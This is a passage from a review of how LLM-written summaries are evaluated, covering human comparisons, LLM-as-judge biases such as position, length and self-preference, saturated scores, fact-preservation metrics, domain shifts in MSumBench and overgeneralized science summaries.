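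The raters also probably could not check everything. The longest excerpts in CNNSum contain about 128,000 tokens and would take hours to read. Raters who skimmed them might have scored a summary as informative because it contained many specific details. Agreement between raters on informativeness was highest on this dataset, with an alpha of 0.84, which would be surprising if every rater had read the excerpts in full and independently.

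Experts don't consistently prefer either human or model summaries. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a short review on one clinical question. Three models, all now superseded, wrote reviews on the same questions from abstracts in a medical database. Each specialist then judged the reviews on five of the other questions, without knowing who had written them. They preferred the human review in 26 of 50 cases, whereas choosing at random among the four reviews would give about 12. The human reviews scored 8.14 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 7.34 for Sonnet, the best of the models.

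That difference was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size can easily miss a real one. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* estimated that a test on 100 documents would detect a small difference between two systems only about 20% of the time. The specialists' comments suggest that the scores left out details they valued, such as drug doses, the choice of references and signs of clinical experience.

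*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's one-sentence patient summaries with sentences that physicians had written during real visits. Other emergency physicians rated the model's summaries higher for accuracy, at 4.18 to 3.40 out of 5. But they could check both summaries only against the records available to the model, so a correct detail that the treating physician had learned from the patient might have looked like an error. The treating physicians were also writing at work, often with interruptions, while the specialists in the headache study were writing for publication-style reviews.

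Raters' beliefs about authorship can also affect their judgements. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 55% of participants who knew how each research abstract had been written preferred the human-written one that a model had edited. Participants without this information had no significant preference. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues hid the authorship of their summaries, but Pu and colleagues don't report whether they did. Raters may be able to guess authorship even when it is hidden, since the headache specialists identified the human review 64% of the time.

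### One choice or several scores

An overall rating can hide differences that cancel out. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries. The model's summaries were less complete but more concise, and the median total score was 14 out of 15 for both. Despite the equal totals, both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%.

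Scores for separate qualities can also make a difference look clearer than an overall choice does. The emergency physicians rated GPT-4o's summaries significantly higher on all three qualities they scored, but preferred them overall in 50 of 99 cases. They preferred the physician's summary in 38 cases and the other 11 were ties. Excluding ties, the model won 57% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 67%, so the preference could be due to chance.

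The 2026 study collected both kinds of judgement, and human writers also came first in the overall ranking, so an overall judgement doesn't automatically favour models. But the raters ranked the summaries only after scoring their informativeness and faithfulness, which may have led them to give content more weight than the students in 2023, who simply chose the better summary. Researchers would need to test this by giving the same summaries to two groups of raters, each with a different task.

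### Instructions, document length and newer models

Every model in the 2026 study received the same detailed instruction for a given dataset, so a poor instruction could have held the models back. Besides the detailed and one-sentence instructions, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tried two others on the same 120 documents. The figures are the percentages of comparisons that the human references won.

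| Instruction to the models | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (main study) | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| One sentence | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| List the main claims first | 66% | 65% | 42% | 54% |
| Write a draft, then correct it | 69% | 64% | 44% | 56% |

Asking the models to list claims or correct a draft improved their content a little, but people still won about two-thirds of those comparisons. Changing the temperature made almost no difference. The instructions therefore probably don't explain the human lead, although they weren't tailored to individual models, as a developer's might be.

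Document length may explain more. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length and used language models to judge the summaries. The human lead rose from 0.18 points on the shortest papers to 0.54 on the longest for informativeness, and from 0.26 to 0.57 for faithfulness. The models were slightly ahead on coherence for the shortest papers but 0.13 points behind for the longest. The single news articles used in 2023 were an easier test in this respect. But people led on informativeness and faithfulness even for the shortest papers, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

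Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues ran their models between March and May 2026, and newer models have come out since. The human lead of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale is small enough for a better model to close, particularly on short documents, where the lead was smaller. Finding out whether any model has done so would require a new comparison with human summaries of similar quality.

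## Language models as judges, and scores that no longer separate models

Three crowd workers evaluated the summaries of every document in the 2026 study. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or rank summaries, is faster and cheaper and doesn't need a reference summary. But its choice can depend on which summary comes first in the prompt, and on several datasets it now gives every model almost the same score.

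### How G-Eval produces a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that later studies still copy or use as a baseline. A person first writes a short description of the task and a definition of one quality. The definition of coherence, for example, requires a summary to build "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". The judge model then writes its own evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5. Finally, the model receives the description, definition and steps, along with the article and one summary, and fills in the score.

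In the second step, the judge checks whether the summary covers the key points, which measures coverage rather than coherence. A judge following these steps could therefore mark down a fully coherent summary for leaving something out. *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found that GPT-4 sometimes penalised summaries for reasons unrelated to the quality it was rating.

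Models asked for a score usually give a whole number, and often the same one, so many summaries tie. G-Eval breaks these ties by using the probability that the model assigns to each possible score:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5.

Suppose 3 is the most likely score for each of two summaries, with a probability of 0.6. For the first summary, the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 2 and 0.3 to a score of 4, so the weighted score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. For the second, these two probabilities are swapped, so the weighted score is 2.8. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu, Iter and colleagues asked it for each score 20 times and used the share of each answer as its probability.

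They tested the method on the expert ratings that Fabbri and colleagues collected for CNN/DailyMail summaries. The table gives the summary-level Spearman correlation, averaged over four qualities. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 |
| UniEval (a smaller model trained to evaluate text) | 0.474 |
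| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 |
| The same, without the written steps | 0.500 |
| The same, without probability weighting | 0.502 |
| GPT-4 simply asked for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 |

Most of G-Eval's advantage over ROUGE comes from GPT-4 itself. The written steps and the weighting each add less than 0.02, and simply asking it for a score does about as well as UniEval. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) tried several prompts on the same ratings and found that adding detail to the prompt changed the judge's agreement with people considerably but rarely improved it.

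### Rating one summary or comparing two

G-Eval rates one summary at a time. A pairwise judge sees two summaries of the same document and picks the better one. Pairwise judging can separate two summaries that would both have received a 4, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. It also requires more judgements. Rating eight models on 100 documents takes 800, while comparing every pair of models takes 2,800, or 5,600 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

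Pairwise judging isn't always more accurate than rating texts one at a time. *HypoEval* (2025) describes a judge that rates summaries and other texts individually. Its scores agreed with human ratings better than those of a pairwise ranking method in 16 of 18 tests with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and in 13 of 18 with a version of Llama 3.3.

### The effects of length and order

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a judge's choice between two summaries depends on their length and order. Four open-weight models summarised 200 science articles published by the Guardian between July and October 2025. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, one of which had also written summaries in a different setup. Each judge made 2,400 judgements, comparing all six pairs of summaries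 for every article in both orders.

The longer summary won about 74% of the time. Zarei and colleagues then set a target length for each summary of 10% of the article's length. A program counted the words in each draft, and the model rewrote it until it was within 10% of the target. With these summaries, the longer one won 57% of the time. Bias doesn't explain all of the original preference for longer summaries, because a longer summary can contain more useful information. One model's first drafts were typically less than a quarter of the target length, so a judge could have had good reason to reject them.

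Zarei and colleagues used the length-controlled summaries to test the effect of order. Each judge saw a pair twice, with the summaries swapped the second time. If it both times chose whichever summary came first, or both times whichever came second, its choice depended on position. GPT-OSS-120b did this for 24% of pairs in its better layout, and DeepSeek for 53% in its worse one. A judge that answered at random would do it for half of them.

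The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for only 1%. When the article came after the summaries, it chose the first for 7% and the second for 26%. Seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout showed this bias, so an apparent preference for the first answer may come from the prompt's layout.

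The simplest remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times. This removes contradictory choices, but it can leave few usable results. Allowing ties can increase disagreement between the two orders, even though a judge that can't separate two summaries no longer has to guess. When Zarei and colleagues added this option to the basic prompt, disagreement rose in six of eight cases, partly because judges often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek's disagreement rose from 53% to 70% with the article first, even though it almost never declared a tie.

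In a more elaborate procedure, the judge first wrote a short analysis of each summary separately, then compared the two on four qualities, with ties allowed. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when the judge compared the same four qualities without the analyses or ties, but that baseline was unusually poor. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was 36% under the full procedure and 28% when the judge only had to name the better summary.

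The full procedure also left most comparisons without a winner. Judges declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases, and the same summary won both times in only 9% to 29%. Disagreement remained highest on informativeness, the quality that matters most when choosing between two fluent models. The median was 43%, compared with 4% on fluency. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results show when a judge's choices conflict but not how often its consistent choices are right.

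### A preference for machine-written summaries

A judge may also favour its own summaries. This bias is hard to distinguish from a correct judgement, because a strong model may have written the better summary. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates the two by having other models judge the same pairs of XSum summaries. It counts a model's preference for its own summary as unjustified if the other judges prefer the rival's. The study found that models persistently chose their own summaries when told which ones they had written.

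The evidence from blind comparisons is mixed. In Zarei and colleagues' study, only GPT-OSS-120b both wrote and judged summaries. With the article first and no ties allowed, its summaries won 55.1% of their comparisons when it judged and 55.3% when the other judges did. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries but Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own.

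Evaluators can avoid the problem by excluding a model's judgements of its own work. But this doesn't help if judges favour machine-written text in general. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine small models compare human and machine summaries of 562 news and how-to articles. The human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, the machine summaries had a target of 100, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The judges rarely chose the human summary. All but one favoured the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words with the human one. Even summaries by a model with only a billion parameters benefited from the preference for machine text.

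Some of this preference may be justified. About half of the articles came from CNN/DailyMail, and people also tend to prefer good models' summaries to that dataset's references. Liu, Iter and colleagues ran a better test because they used the freelance writers' summaries from the 2023 news study. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than the writers' summaries, even for pairs where people had preferred the writer's. This suggests a real bias, although the raters in that study agreed so little that some of their preferences could easily have been reversed.

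A biased judge can still rank models fairly if it favours all of them equally. The bias matters more when a benchmark compares models with people, or when developers use the judge's scores to train a model, which may then learn to write in ways the judge overrates.

### Judges and older metrics on seven datasets

The meta-evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much a judge's reliability varies. Besides the 14 older metrics, they tested three small open models as judges, both separately and in combination, on the same seven datasets. The datasets cover news, science, government, social media and patents. The judges, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, rated each summary from 1 to 5 and briefly explained their ratings. The table gives Kendall's tau with human ratings. The judges' score is for their majority vote, and the middle column shows whichever conventional metric did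 best in that row.

| | ROUGE-L | Best conventional metric | Three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval), accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| News (SummEval), coverage | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| News (SummEval), fluency | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| News (XSum), accuracy | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail), accuracy | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Reddit posts, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Reddit posts, coverage | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
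| Scientific papers, accuracy | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Scientific papers, coverage | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Government reports, accuracy | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Government reports, coverage | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The judges did best on news and badly on government reports, where their coverage scores had no relation to the human ones. On scientific papers, a version of the entailment metric SummaC was much better than the judges at ranking systems by accuracy. On patents, the judges had a τ of 0.95 for coverage, but the values in that column are consistent with a ranking of only about five systems, and so only ten pairs to order.

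The middle column makes the conventional metrics look better than they would be in practice, because nobody would know beforehand which of the 14 to choose. On SummEval, the best of them for coverage was the Dale-Chall readability formula. It uses only sentence length and the number of unfamiliar words, so it can't measure whether a summary leaves anything out. Its τ of 0.60 probably reflects some difference in style between these systems, and there is little reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

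The rows aren't fully comparable either. The XSum and CNN/DailyMail sets each contain summaries by a single system, so agreement there can only be measured at the summary level. The SummEval figures look like system-level results, since G-Eval with GPT-4 averaged a τ of only 0.42 on the same ratings at the summary level. The choice of level can change the result substantially. For factual consistency on SummEval, *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* reports that ROUGE-1's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.15 at the summary level and 0.74 at the system level.

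Nguyen and colleagues attribute the poor results on scientific papers and government reports to document length, which they give as about 27,000 words on average. The true figure is probably closer to 4,500, because their table seems to count characters instead of words. It lists the SummEval summaries at 343 "words", but typical CNN/DailyMail summaries have 50 or 60. If so, these judges had trouble with documents of quite ordinary length. Larger and newer models might do better, but the study didn't include any.

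Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. On the accuracy of SummEval summaries, the three judges scored τ values of 0.53, 0.68 and 0.78 individually, and their majority vote scored 0.84. On the coverage of government reports, all three had slightly negative values, and their majority vote only reached zero.

Stronger judges may also share mistakes. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several models whether articles supported their summaries, using 7,793 examples in several languages. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Both models matched the human answers less well than an older metric did, though that metric had been trained on the same dataset and so had learned the raters' habits. A vote between two judges that agree this often would correct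 few errors.

### When every model gets nearly full marks

Scores are saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum. Early signs of this appeared in 2023, when *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* reported that GPT-4 gave one system 5 out of 5 for consistency on all 100 summaries. Because those scores didn't vary, the study couldn't calculate their correlation with human ratings. Human ratings can saturate too. *HypoEval* notes that the experts' scores for consistency and fluency on SummEval are heavily skewed towards 5.

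Fahimi and colleagues found little difference between models' scores when they evaluated newer and cheaper models for commercial use. They had GPT-4.1 score eight models' summaries of 445 contracts on four qualities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference between the best and worst model was 0.002 for hallucination, 0.025 for understandability and 0.057 for faithfulness. The result was similar on three public collections of papers, government reports and patents, where five models all averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for hallucination, with 10 meaning none.

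A near-perfect score can mean that the summaries contain almost no errors or that the judge can't find them, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. A judge might miss errors in summaries of contracts because contracts are long and dense. Even a gap of 0.002 could be a real difference if the scores hardly varied from one sample of contracts to another, but this is hard to know because Fahimi and colleagues didn't publish confidence intervals.

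### Rewarding the main facts

Like FineSurE, their solution checks each summary against a list of key facts, which GPT-4.1 has divided into main points and supporting details. Every model faces the same list. The Fact Preservation Score is

FPS = (main facts kept / main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / supporting facts).

One of their examples is a Windows settings page about camera access, with four main facts and three supporting ones. A small model's summary keeps two main facts and one supporting fact, so it scores 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33. GPT-4o's summary keeps three main facts and two supporting ones, and scores 3/4 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.25. A summary that kept all seven facts would score 0.

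The formula therefore penalises detail heavily. This is sometimes sensible, because a summary should leave some things out. But one of the supporting facts here is that some desktop apps may still use the camera when the setting is off. Including this fact lowers the score, even though a reader worried about privacy might consider it the most important one on the page. Fahimi and colleagues advise against relying on FPS alone for documents such as clinical trial protocols, whose summaries must keep the details.

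They also propose two related scores. The Question Preservation Score (QPS) applies the same formula to questions that the summary answers. The Entity Preservation Score (EPS) is the share of listed details about people, organisations, products and other named things that the summary keeps. These are the results for the contracts, together with two of the judge's original scores:

| | Faithfulness | Completeness | FPS | QPS | EPS |
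|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

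The gap between the best and worst model is 0.34 on FPS, 0.48 on QPS and 0.32 on EPS. Fahimi and colleagues stress that GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, beat every larger one on QPS and EPS, and in their table it also leads on FPS. They argue that a company relying on the judge's scores would have paid for a larger model that performs worse.

The table doesn't fully support that argument. GPT-4.1-mini was already first on the judge's completeness score, which had not saturated. Apart from a tie between two Gemini models, FPS and QPS rank the eight models in the same order as completeness. Most of the extra spread also comes from GPT-4o, whose summaries left out far more than the others'. Without it, the gap between best and worst falls to 0.11 on FPS, 0.15 on QPS and 0.18 on EPS, compared with 0.08 on completeness.

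The new scores did change the models' ranking on a second dataset, 235 screenshots from bug reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on completeness but seventh of eight on FPS. The human summaries scored 0.40 on FPS, below seven of the eight models, and came last on QPS. Either the human summaries were poor, or the formula penalises details that people included for good reason.

### Four ways to choose the wrong model

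Fahimi and colleagues also describe four failures of ROUGE-L and the judge's overall score. They compared five models on financial documents and on government reports and bills. In one setting the models summarised each document separately, and in the other they summarised a group of related documents in 100 words.

The most serious failure is that the two measures never agreed on the best model.

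| | Best by ROUGE-L | Best by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, separate | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Government, separate | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Financial, grouped | GPT-4.1-mini | Internal-L |
| Government, grouped | GPT-4.1-mini | Internal-L |

The paper doesn't identify Internal-L, a proprietary model. For each of these tasks, a company would have chosen a different model depending on the metric it used, and without human ratings there is no way to know which choice was better. But there are only four comparisons, and two metrics that each picked one of the five models at random would disagree on all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). For separate documents, the judge's top two models were also less than 0.1 points apart on a ten-point scale, so its choice of winner may have been close to arbitrary.

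The sharp fall in hallucination scores for grouped documents, described earlier, is another judging failure. Fahimi and colleagues read 30 of the low-scoring summaries and concluded that the judge had wrongly marked omissions as hallucinations. It had compared each summary with a reference of about 450 to 600 words, and could mark down the statement that a permit programme "was amended", for example, because the reference also gave the number and year of the law.

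The third failure concerns comparisons between subjects. The best ROUGE-L score for separate documents was 0.228 on the government texts and 0.111 on the financial ones. The best judge scores were almost identical, at 9.44 and 9.40. A company that compared ROUGE scores across departments might wrongly conclude that its financial summaries were half as good.

Internal-L had the highest judge scores for grouped documents and also broke the 100-word limit most often. A bias towards longer summaries would produce this result, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra words caused the high scores. Fahimi and colleagues also tried an instruction with no word limit, written for customer service staff. The best judge score fell from 6.69 to 5.80 on the government texts and from 6.82 to 5.76 on the financial ones. Since they changed both the length limit and the purpose of the summary, either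 change could explain the drop.

### Whether a wider spread is a better ranking

All eight named models date from 2024 or 2025 and have successors, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model now. The method also depends heavily on GPT-4.1, which extracted the facts, decided which were important, judged the summaries and was one of the models ranked. If its choice of important facts in a contract is unusual, models that make similar choices will score higher. The winner, GPT-4.1-mini, belongs to the same family. GPT-4.1 came only third on FPS and QPS, so any such advantage was not decisive, but a second extractor from another company would be a useful check.

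The larger gap in the evidence is that Fahimi and colleagues didn't compare FPS with human preferences, a comparison they propose as future work. It is easy to spread scores out. Rescaling BERTScore, for example, stretches the differences between systems without changing their order. A new score is useful only if its larger differences correspond to differences that matter to readers. One direct test would be to show lawyers pairs of contract summaries that the judge scored almost equally but FPS scored far apart, and see which ones they chose.

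## What changes when the domain changes

Models can all score higher on ROUGE-L for government reports than for earnings calls, and the same model may still be best. But their ranking can also change, which matters more to anyone using a news benchmark to choose a model for contracts or medical records.

### Why a result on news may not carry over

Specialised documents are often longer than news articles. In a benchmark described below, news articles average 504 words and government reports 3,401. A 100-word summary is about a fifth as long as the average article but only a thirty-fourth as long as the average report, so the model has to leave out far more and has more chances to omit something important. *Towards Quantitative Summarization Evaluation* (2026) tested documents of up to 32,000 tokens and found that performance fell substantially beyond 16,000. Testing on short articles therefore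 can't show which models best summarise documents this long.

The important content may also come later than it does in news. A scientific paper, for example, may explain the limits of its findings only in the last few pages.

Specialist terms make paraphrasing riskier. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, cite a medical abstract reporting that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Many newspaper readers would see no difference, but to a medical researcher the first statement describes a correlation and the second claims a cause. The correlation could exist because people with healthy habits also differ from others in other ways.

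The details a summary can leave out also depend on the domain. A train's departure time is a minor detail in most news stories, but it may be the main point of a booking conversation.

The same number of errors can also do very different amounts of harm. Suppose two models each make 100 claims. Model A makes four minor errors, and Model B makes two errors, one minor and one in a drug dose. Faithfulness is 96% for A and 98% for B. If a hospital considers a wrong dose 50 times as bad as a minor error, the weighted error total is 4 for A and 51 for B. For a news digest that never mentions doses, B could still be the better choice.

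### MSumBench: six domains in two languages

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* introduced MSumBench, a benchmark with different criteria for each domain. It has 25 documents from each of six domains: news articles, medical papers, government reports, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Qwen 2.5 flagged doubtful sentences, and bilingual reviewers corrected those.

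Eight models summarised the documents. Six were prompted general-purpose models from 2024, all now superseded. The other two, BART and mT5, are older models fine-tuned for summarisation. BART handles only English, so it summarised none of the Chinese documents.

To decide what a summary in each domain should contain, the researchers looked for recurring kinds of content in existing human summaries. The categories for meetings include decisions and proposals, while those for medical papers include experiments and treatments. GPT-4o then listed the key facts in each document and discarded any that fitted no category. Three models checked the remaining facts and kept those a majority approved.

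Two experts compared these lists with lists from an earlier method that treats every domain alike. They preferred the new lists about three-quarters of the time, ranging from 62% for meetings to 90% for medical papers. About a third of the facts on the new lists were missing from the general ones, so changing the criteria can considerably change a model's coverage score even if its summaries stay the same. The categories still reflect patterns in old summaries rather than advice from doctors or officials. Each domain also has only one set of categories, although one reader of a medical paper may want to know the treatment and another the number of people affected.

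One copy of Llama 3.1 70B defended each summary sentence as faithful to the source, and another looked for errors, both citing sentences from the source. A third copy reviewed their arguments and proposed a verdict. Three crowd workers then read the arguments and the proposed verdict, and each decided for themselves whether the sentence was faithful.

On a sample of sentences, the workers' labels had a balanced accuracy of 93% against labels agreed on by two experts. The figure was 80% for UniSumEval, an earlier benchmark whose workers saw only one model's verdict. When those workers were wrong, their label matched the model's verdict 95% of the time, so many of them had probably accepted it without checking. The two samples contained different sentences, so the debate may not account for the whole improvement. Llama was also one of the models being evaluated, and its arguments could have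 influenced the workers in its favour.

### Which rankings moved and which held

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* gives every model's scores by domain. These are the percentages of English summary sentences that the workers judged faithful:

| | News | Medical papers | Reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
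| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.2 | 83.7 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 80.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 81.3 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94.9 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 93.6 | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| BART (fine-tuned) | 93.9 | 76.3 | 83.0 | 76.0 | 50.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.7 | 76.4 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 78.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 80.1 | 82.5 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.6 | 86.9 | 88.3 | 97.4 | 74.7 | 84.2 |
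| mT5 (fine-tuned) | 22.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Gemini ranked seventh on news and first on medical papers. Its own score hardly changed, while the other five general models scored 6 to 14 points lower on the papers. On news, BART was only about two points behind Claude and was ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini. On meetings it was 30 points behind Claude, so choosing it for meetings because it was faithful on news would have been a serious mistake.

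The order of the models by completeness, or coverage, was much more stable. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the order on news and the order in each other domain. mT5 came last every time, which makes the rankings look more alike, so the table also gives the correlations without it.

| Agreement with the news ranking | Medical papers | Reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
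| Faithfulness, all eight models | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Faithfulness, without mT5 | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Completeness, all eight models | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Completeness, without mT5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Claude, Gemini, Qwen and GPT-4o were the top four for completeness in all six English domains, though their order varied. BART was always seventh. A buyer could therefore have used the news results to shortlist models with good coverage, but not to pick the most faithful one.

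Chance probably explains some of the movement in the faithfulness rankings. Each score comes from only about 110 summary sentences, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of five or six points. The six general models were also closer together on faithfulness, where the gap between best and worst was 8 to 19 points depending on the domain, than on completeness, where it was 14 to 27 points. Models separated by larger gaps are more likely to keep their order when the domain changes, whatever is being measured.

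The scores also help separate the effect of document length from other effects. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o included on average 72% of the key facts from short booking conversations, 62% from news articles, 43% from reports and 40% from medical papers. Coverage was lower for longer documents, as expected, although the summaries of medical papers were also unusually short for the number of facts to cover. But coverage of meetings was only 49%, even though the meetings were about as long as the news articles and their summaries had about as much space per key fact. Something other than length must have made meetings harder to summarise, perhaps that important points are scattered through a conversation.

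Changing the language had little effect on the average rankings. On faithfulness, the six general models kept the same order in Chinese except that Gemini moved ahead of Gemma. The scores fell, but by very different amounts. Gemini's average completeness dropped from 54.8 to 53.6, while Llama's dropped from 39.2 to 24.8. Results within a domain sometimes changed more than the averages did. Llama was the most faithful model on English reports, at 92.9%, and the least faithful of the six on Chinese ones, at 72.0%. However, the Chinese documents were translations, and the workers judged English translations of the Chinese summaries, so translation errors could have affected both the summaries and the judgements.

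The evaluation methods were also less reliable in some domains. The entailment metric AlignScore correlated with human faithfulness scores at 0.73 on news but only 0.28 on bookings. The workers agreed with one another less about faithfulness on medical papers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46) than on news (0.67). Checking a claim about an experiment is harder for people who don't know the field, so the evidence about models is weaker in some of the domains where errors are most serious.

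### Models judging their own summaries

MSumBench also used four of the models as judges. The earlier finding that Claude overrated its own summaries and Llama underrated its own comes from comparing each judge's scores for its own work with the scores the other three gave it. Models that wrote better summaries also tended to be better judges, with a correlation of 0.71.

This comparison can't separate a preference for one's own summaries from general leniency. If Claude gave every model high marks, it would appear to favour itself. Baumgärtel, Bono and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, used a better measure. They calculated how much higher each judge scored a summary than the other two judges did, then checked whether this gap was larger for models from the judge's own company. For the Anthropic judge, the gap was 0.30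 points larger on a five-point scale. The OpenAI and Mistral judges showed no clear preference for their own companies' models. Baumgärtel and colleagues reduced the effect of this bias by using the median of the three judges' scores.

### Science: when a summary claims too much

Peters and Chin-Yee studied an error that would matter less in most news summaries, which is to make a research finding sound more general than it was. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Two experts recorded whether each text contained a broad conclusion of any of three kinds:

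- a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", with no mention of how many people it applied to
- a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds beyond the people studied
- a recommendation to do something

In one abstract, the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" at two specific doses, over 26 weeks, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". It left out the doses and duration and added a safety claim that was not in the original conclusion.

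The table gives the percentage of texts with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. In the second condition, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

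Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model here except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, and they tried only one wording of that request. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

For the full articles, summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were compared with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds are not percentages. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, for example, the odds would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08, which corresponds to 68% of the models' summaries, a little over twice the experts' rate.

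Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that abstracts are unusually cautious and therefore a narrow standard. Readers expect a summary to explain what a study means, and researchers generalise freely in their discussion sections. On this view, the study Grawitch criticises measures changes in wording but can't show which changes are misleading.

The objection has some merit. For the four older models in the study, 0.5% to 5% of summaries added a recommendation that the abstract lacked, but up to 27% replaced a limited statement with one about a whole category, so most of the recorded changes were of the milder kinds. But the experts who wrote summaries for *NEJM Journal Watch* used broad conclusions about as often as the original articles did. Interpreting a study for readers evidently doesn't require broader claims, at least when the readers are doctors. The wording may also affect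 readers differently. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) describes mismatches in how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements about whole categories.

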